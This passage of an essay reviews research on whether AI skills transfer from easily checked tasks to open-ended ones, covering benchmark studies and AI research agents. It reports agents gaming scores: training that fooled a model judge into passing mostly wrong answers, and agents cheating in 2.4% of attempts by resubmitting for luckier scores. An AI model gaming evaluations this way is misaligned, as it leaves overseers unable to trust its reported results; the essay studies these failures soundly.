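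Wei's main evidence is that nearly all popular benchmarks of the past ten years meet the first four conditions, and that models have solved most of the benchmarks that are easy to verify. But he says it would be hard for a benchmark to become popular without meeting these conditions. His evidence therefore comes from tasks that researchers chose partly because they were easy to check. If models had become just as good at assessing driving charges, no popular benchmark would have shown it.

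Wei's claim of proportionality is also too strong. Anyone with a computer can instantly check a proposed factorisation of a 600-digit number by multiplying the factors, but nobody has a practical way to find the factors when the number is the product of two large primes. Wei could answer that this task isn't "possible to solve", or that it fails his fifth condition because a near miss gets no credit. The first answer makes his prediction hard to refute, since any easily checked task that AI hasn't solved might turn out to be impossible. Olympiad proofs are an exception in the other direction. They are much harder to check than numerical answers, yet models went from mostly failing to full marks in under a year and a half.

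A model judge meets three of Wei's conditions even if it grades badly, because it is fast, can grade many answers at once and can give scores on a scale. In Zhou's case, training raised the share of answers the judge passed to 94%, but only a fifth of the answers were right. Wei's claim is therefore more accurate as a claim about scores. Training will quickly raise almost any score that a computer can produce with little compute, but the model gets better at the task only if the score tracks quality.

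### Training on mathematics and testing on conversation

Researchers can measure transfer directly by training copies of one model on different tasks and testing every copy on both checkable and open-ended tasks. Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) did this in *Where and What to Reward?* with Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open model that hadn't yet been trained to act as an assistant. They trained each copy on 5,000 prompts with the same method, varying only the prompts and the reward, which came either from a verifier or from a reward model that predicts people's preferences.

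The table gives scores on two checkable tests, MATH-500 for mathematics and HumanEval for code, and two conversation tests, AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard. In the conversation tests, a model judge compares each answer with one from a fixed baseline model, and the score is the percentage of comparisons won. AlpacaEval's score includes a correction for answer length.

| Training prompts | Reward | MATH-500 | HumanEval | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
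|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 71.6 | 58.5 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Mathematics | Verifier | 79.8 | 82.9 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Several subjects | Verifier | 77.6 | 84.2 | 35.1 | 65.9 |
| Mathematics | Reward model | 78.8 | 81.1 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Several subjects | Reward model | 78.6 | 78.0 | 47.8 | 73.7 |
| Chat | Reward model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

Training on mathematics with a verifier clearly improved conversation scores, but how much carried over depended on the test. On AlpacaEval, the score rose by 25.6 points, which is 45% of the 56.9-point gain from training on chat. On Arena-Hard, it rose by 37.7 points, which is 71% of the 52.9-point gain from training on chat.

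Training on more subjects didn't close the gap, although Amodei's argument might suggest it would. Training with a verifier on questions from several subjects raised the AlpacaEval score only to 35.1. General-Reasoner, a model trained on 46 times as many such questions, scored 30.3. But most of these questions were about science and technology, and all had short answers, so they covered a narrower range than Amodei has in mind.

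Transfer also worked in the other direction. The copy trained on chat never saw a reference answer, but it did almost as well on MATH-500 as the one trained on mathematics. Yin and colleagues suggest that the reward model could partly distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones. Another explanation is that all of this training mostly brought out abilities the model already had. Most of the gain on checkable tasks took only 1,000 prompts, which supports this explanation. If so, the improvement in conversation is weaker evidence about what a model learns from mathematics in particular.

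Some of that improvement may also come from learning basic assistant behavior. A model never trained as an assistant can lose a comparison because it rambles or doesn't answer the request, and almost any practice at completing tasks could help with this. But not all training produces the improvement. When Yin and colleagues trained a copy of the model to imitate 5,000 worked mathematics solutions, it scored 5.2 on AlpacaEval and 25.5 on Arena-Hard, about the same as the model without this training.

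The study supports a modest version of the official's inference, at least for small models and ordinary chat. It didn't test legal argument, medical advice or long essays. People can often tell whether a chat reply is helpful, so, in Bowkis and colleagues' terms, these tests mostly cover tasks that are easy to supervise.

### When a model judge measures the transfer

A model judge, Qwen2-72B-Instruct, gave the conversation scores in the table, so the scores include the judge's errors. If practice on mathematics led a model to set out every answer in confident numbered steps, the judge might accept more of that model's wrong answers. The model's pass rate would then rise without the model being right more often, as with the persuasive system in the earlier example.

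Yin and colleagues guarded against some errors of this kind by using a version of Arena-Hard that discounts length and formatting. The copy trained on chat still led the one trained on mathematics by 77.0 to 62.8. But this adjustment doesn't correct for cases where the judge mistakes a false statement for a true one.

The comparison between the two copies may also favour the one trained on chat. Its training rewarded high scores from a reward model, and reward models and model judges may share biases. Training with a mathematics verifier did not reward the other copy for exploiting those biases. Part of the gap between their scores could therefore come from the biases, in which case mathematics training transferred a larger share of the real improvement than the scores suggest.

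Asking the judge repeatedly doesn't remove this kind of error. Qian and He (2026) show in *In LLM Reasoning, there is Irrationality on top of Value Misalignment* that the random error from the verdicts shrinks in proportion to 1/√(MKL), where M is the number of questions, K the number of answers per question and L the number of verdicts per answer. Four times as many verdicts per answer would therefore halve the random error. But more verdicts only give a better estimate of the judge's average verdict, which may be wrong.

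### Research with and without a score

Two studies from 2026 tested agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 on AI research. The agents had benchmarks to improve on in one study and an open question in the other.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents two open questions. Each was the central question of a paper that researchers had submitted to the NeurIPS conference but not yet made public, so the agents couldn't look up the findings. One question was how to describe and control the personas that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect when a table of data no longer resembles the data that a prediction model was built for. For each question, an agent had six days, $3,000 of model use and additional computing power to write a conference paper. An author of the original paper, who had spent months on the same problem, reviewed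 the agent's version.

The reviewers gave the papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. Yet the agents had done all the engineering. They searched the literature, repaired crashed machines and ran hundreds of experiments. People had to fix only one bug in the agent software. Nine of 11 collaborators had predicted that the agents would get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve.

The agents' first hypotheses were sensible and resembled those of the original authors, but their reasoning went wrong when early experiments failed. The agent working on tables of data considered and rejected six approaches within 14 hours, with 110 hours left. It then wrote a paper arguing that no detector of the intended kind could work. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the paper, called this "a kind of 'proof by example' fallacy". It is the same mistake as concluding that every integral in the series equals π/2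 because the first seven do.

AI reviewers read the agent's drafts and raised many of the objections that Nguyen later raised. They returned "weak reject" in each of ten rounds of revision, and the agent responded by adding caveats instead of trying another approach. Both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejects everything would have done just as well, and these verdicts don't show that the AI reviewers can recognise good research.

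Two papers are a small sample, and the human reviewers knew that an AI system had written them. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace. They reran one of the questions with GPT-5.6 Sol in different agent software and saw most of the same failures, although this agent spent its $3,000 in just over two days instead of leaving most of it unused. Some of the faults didn't depend on anyone's opinion. For example, both reviewed papers broke a nine-page limit that the agents had been told about.

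#### Agents that could measure their progress

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, gave their agents a score to raise. The agents had to find ways of training small models to stop behaving badly in one of ten ways, such as agreeing with a user's false belief or making claims that a source doesn't support. Each failure had three to five benchmarks. On each benchmark, the score was the share of the possible improvement that a training method achieved:

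(new score − original score)/(perfect score − original score)

A method that raised a benchmark from 60% to 80% would therefore score 0.5. The overall score was the geometric mean of the benchmark scores, which penalises uneven results. Scores of 0.8, 0.8 and 0.1 have an ordinary average of 0.57 but a geometric mean of 0.40, and one benchmark with no improvement reduces the overall score to zero. Methods that significantly damaged the model's general abilities were disqualified.

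Five agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours and shared their results. Each method could use about half an hour of training on one processor. The scores rose for all ten failures. The top method for each failure also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and the improvement generally held in simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour. The results didn't generalise when the agents had only one benchmark to improve on, so even transfer between measures of the same failure depended on having several measures.

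Twenty-eight experienced safety researchers also proposed methods for seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea for all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison favours the agents. The researchers had up to eight hours to write an idea and could not revise it after seeing results, whereas the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 noisy measurements. The agents cheated in 2.4% of their attempts, mostly by resubmitting a method hoping for a luckier score, but none of the reported results came from those attempts.

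#### Why the agents succeeded in one study and failed in the other

The two results are compatible because agents working on the benchmarks didn't have to make some of the decisions that agents in the other study did. An agent in Chen and colleagues' study could see from a leaderboard whether a change had helped and which of 150 methods to build on. It didn't have to decide whether the question was worth asking or whether the evidence was good enough. Starting from a human researcher's idea didn't improve the agents' results, perhaps because they could soon see from the score which ideas worked.

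Kirgis and colleagues' agents had to decide when a small experiment was too weak to justify giving up on a hypothesis. They couldn't tell from ten identical verdicts of "weak reject" whether they were getting closer, which is the problem Wei describes in the fifth condition. This explanation fits both studies, but the studies also differed in other ways. Chen and colleagues' agents worked in teams, could try many short experiments, and didn't have to write a conference paper.

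A benchmark can also give a score without having ground truth. Some of Chen and colleagues' benchmarks use fixed scoring rules, but others rely on a language model's judgement. People had already made the hardest judgement when they chose which benchmarks would represent a failure such as deception. Chen and colleagues say their results may not extend to research that is hard to supervise.

### Relying on conclusions that nobody can test soon

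Amodei's view gives reason for optimism to a developer that wants AI agents to investigate whether its next model will be safe. He says that models already generalise substantially from tasks with verifiable results to tasks without them, and he is "almost certain" that there is a reliable path to the rest. He gives a 90% chance of "a country of geniuses in a data center" within ten years. Part of his remaining doubt is about tasks such as planning a mission to Mars, making a discovery like the gene-editing tool CRISPR or writing a novel. If generalisation fell short, he expects models would still do all the verifiable tasks and some of the others.

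An early experiment by Chen and colleagues gives this view some support. They had Claude Sonnet 5 create training data for an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 raised that version's score in simulated conversations to 65%, compared with 72% for the released model. However, the score covered only the ten failures they were studying.

The commentary *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei* takes the more moderate position that skills learned with verification often work well on other tasks, but less well than on the tasks used in training. Yin and colleagues found something similar for chat.

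Bowkis and colleagues, who work at the UK's AI Security Institute, are more cautious. They point out that a developer can't find out whether an advanced model is safe by putting it where it could do serious harm and watching what happens. Researchers have to rely on substitutes, such as honesty tests, and judge how well the results predict the model's behaviour in use. A developer might train agents to predict the results of existing honesty tests, hoping they will learn to design better ones. But the developer can't measure whether this has worked unless it can already tell a good new test from a bad one.

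They also expect the errors in such research to be hard to find. If developers train agents on reviewers' approval, the remaining mistakes will tend to be ones that reviewers miss. Many studies together may also provide much less evidence than they seem to, because studies can share errors, just as judges on a panel do. Suppose ten papers conclude that a model is safe, and all ten rely on the same assumption, which has a 10% chance of being false. If they would all be wrong without that assumption, there is at least a 10% chance that all ten are wrong.

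Other sciences have often corrected such mistakes over time. Many nineteenth-century physicists believed that light travelled through a substance called the ether, until experiments and a better theory changed their minds. But a developer that wrongly concludes a powerful model is safe may release it before anyone discovers the error.

Even if Amodei is right about whether skill will transfer, Bowkis and colleagues' main worry remains, which is whether anyone could tell that it had. A developer that can't test a conclusion still needs evidence that this kind of conclusion is usually correct. Good results on mathematics or chat provide little of that evidence, and the premature conclusion in Kirgis and colleagues' study is a reason to demand more.

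Bowkis and colleagues suggest giving agents problems that people solved after the agents' training data ended, or problems that experts can judge but the agents' supervisors can't. In both cases, somebody has a good idea of the right answer and can see how often the agents and the people reviewing them get it wrong. Kirgis and colleagues' method is similar, and others can repeat it with new papers and stronger models.

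Until such tests go well, it is sensible to let agents run experiments and search for methods wherever there is a trustworthy score. People would choose what to measure, as Chen and colleagues propose. They would also decide when to abandon a hypothesis and what the results imply. Similarly, the official could have the model check the traffic figures and arithmetic for the driving charge, and decide herself how much weight to give the nurse's costs.
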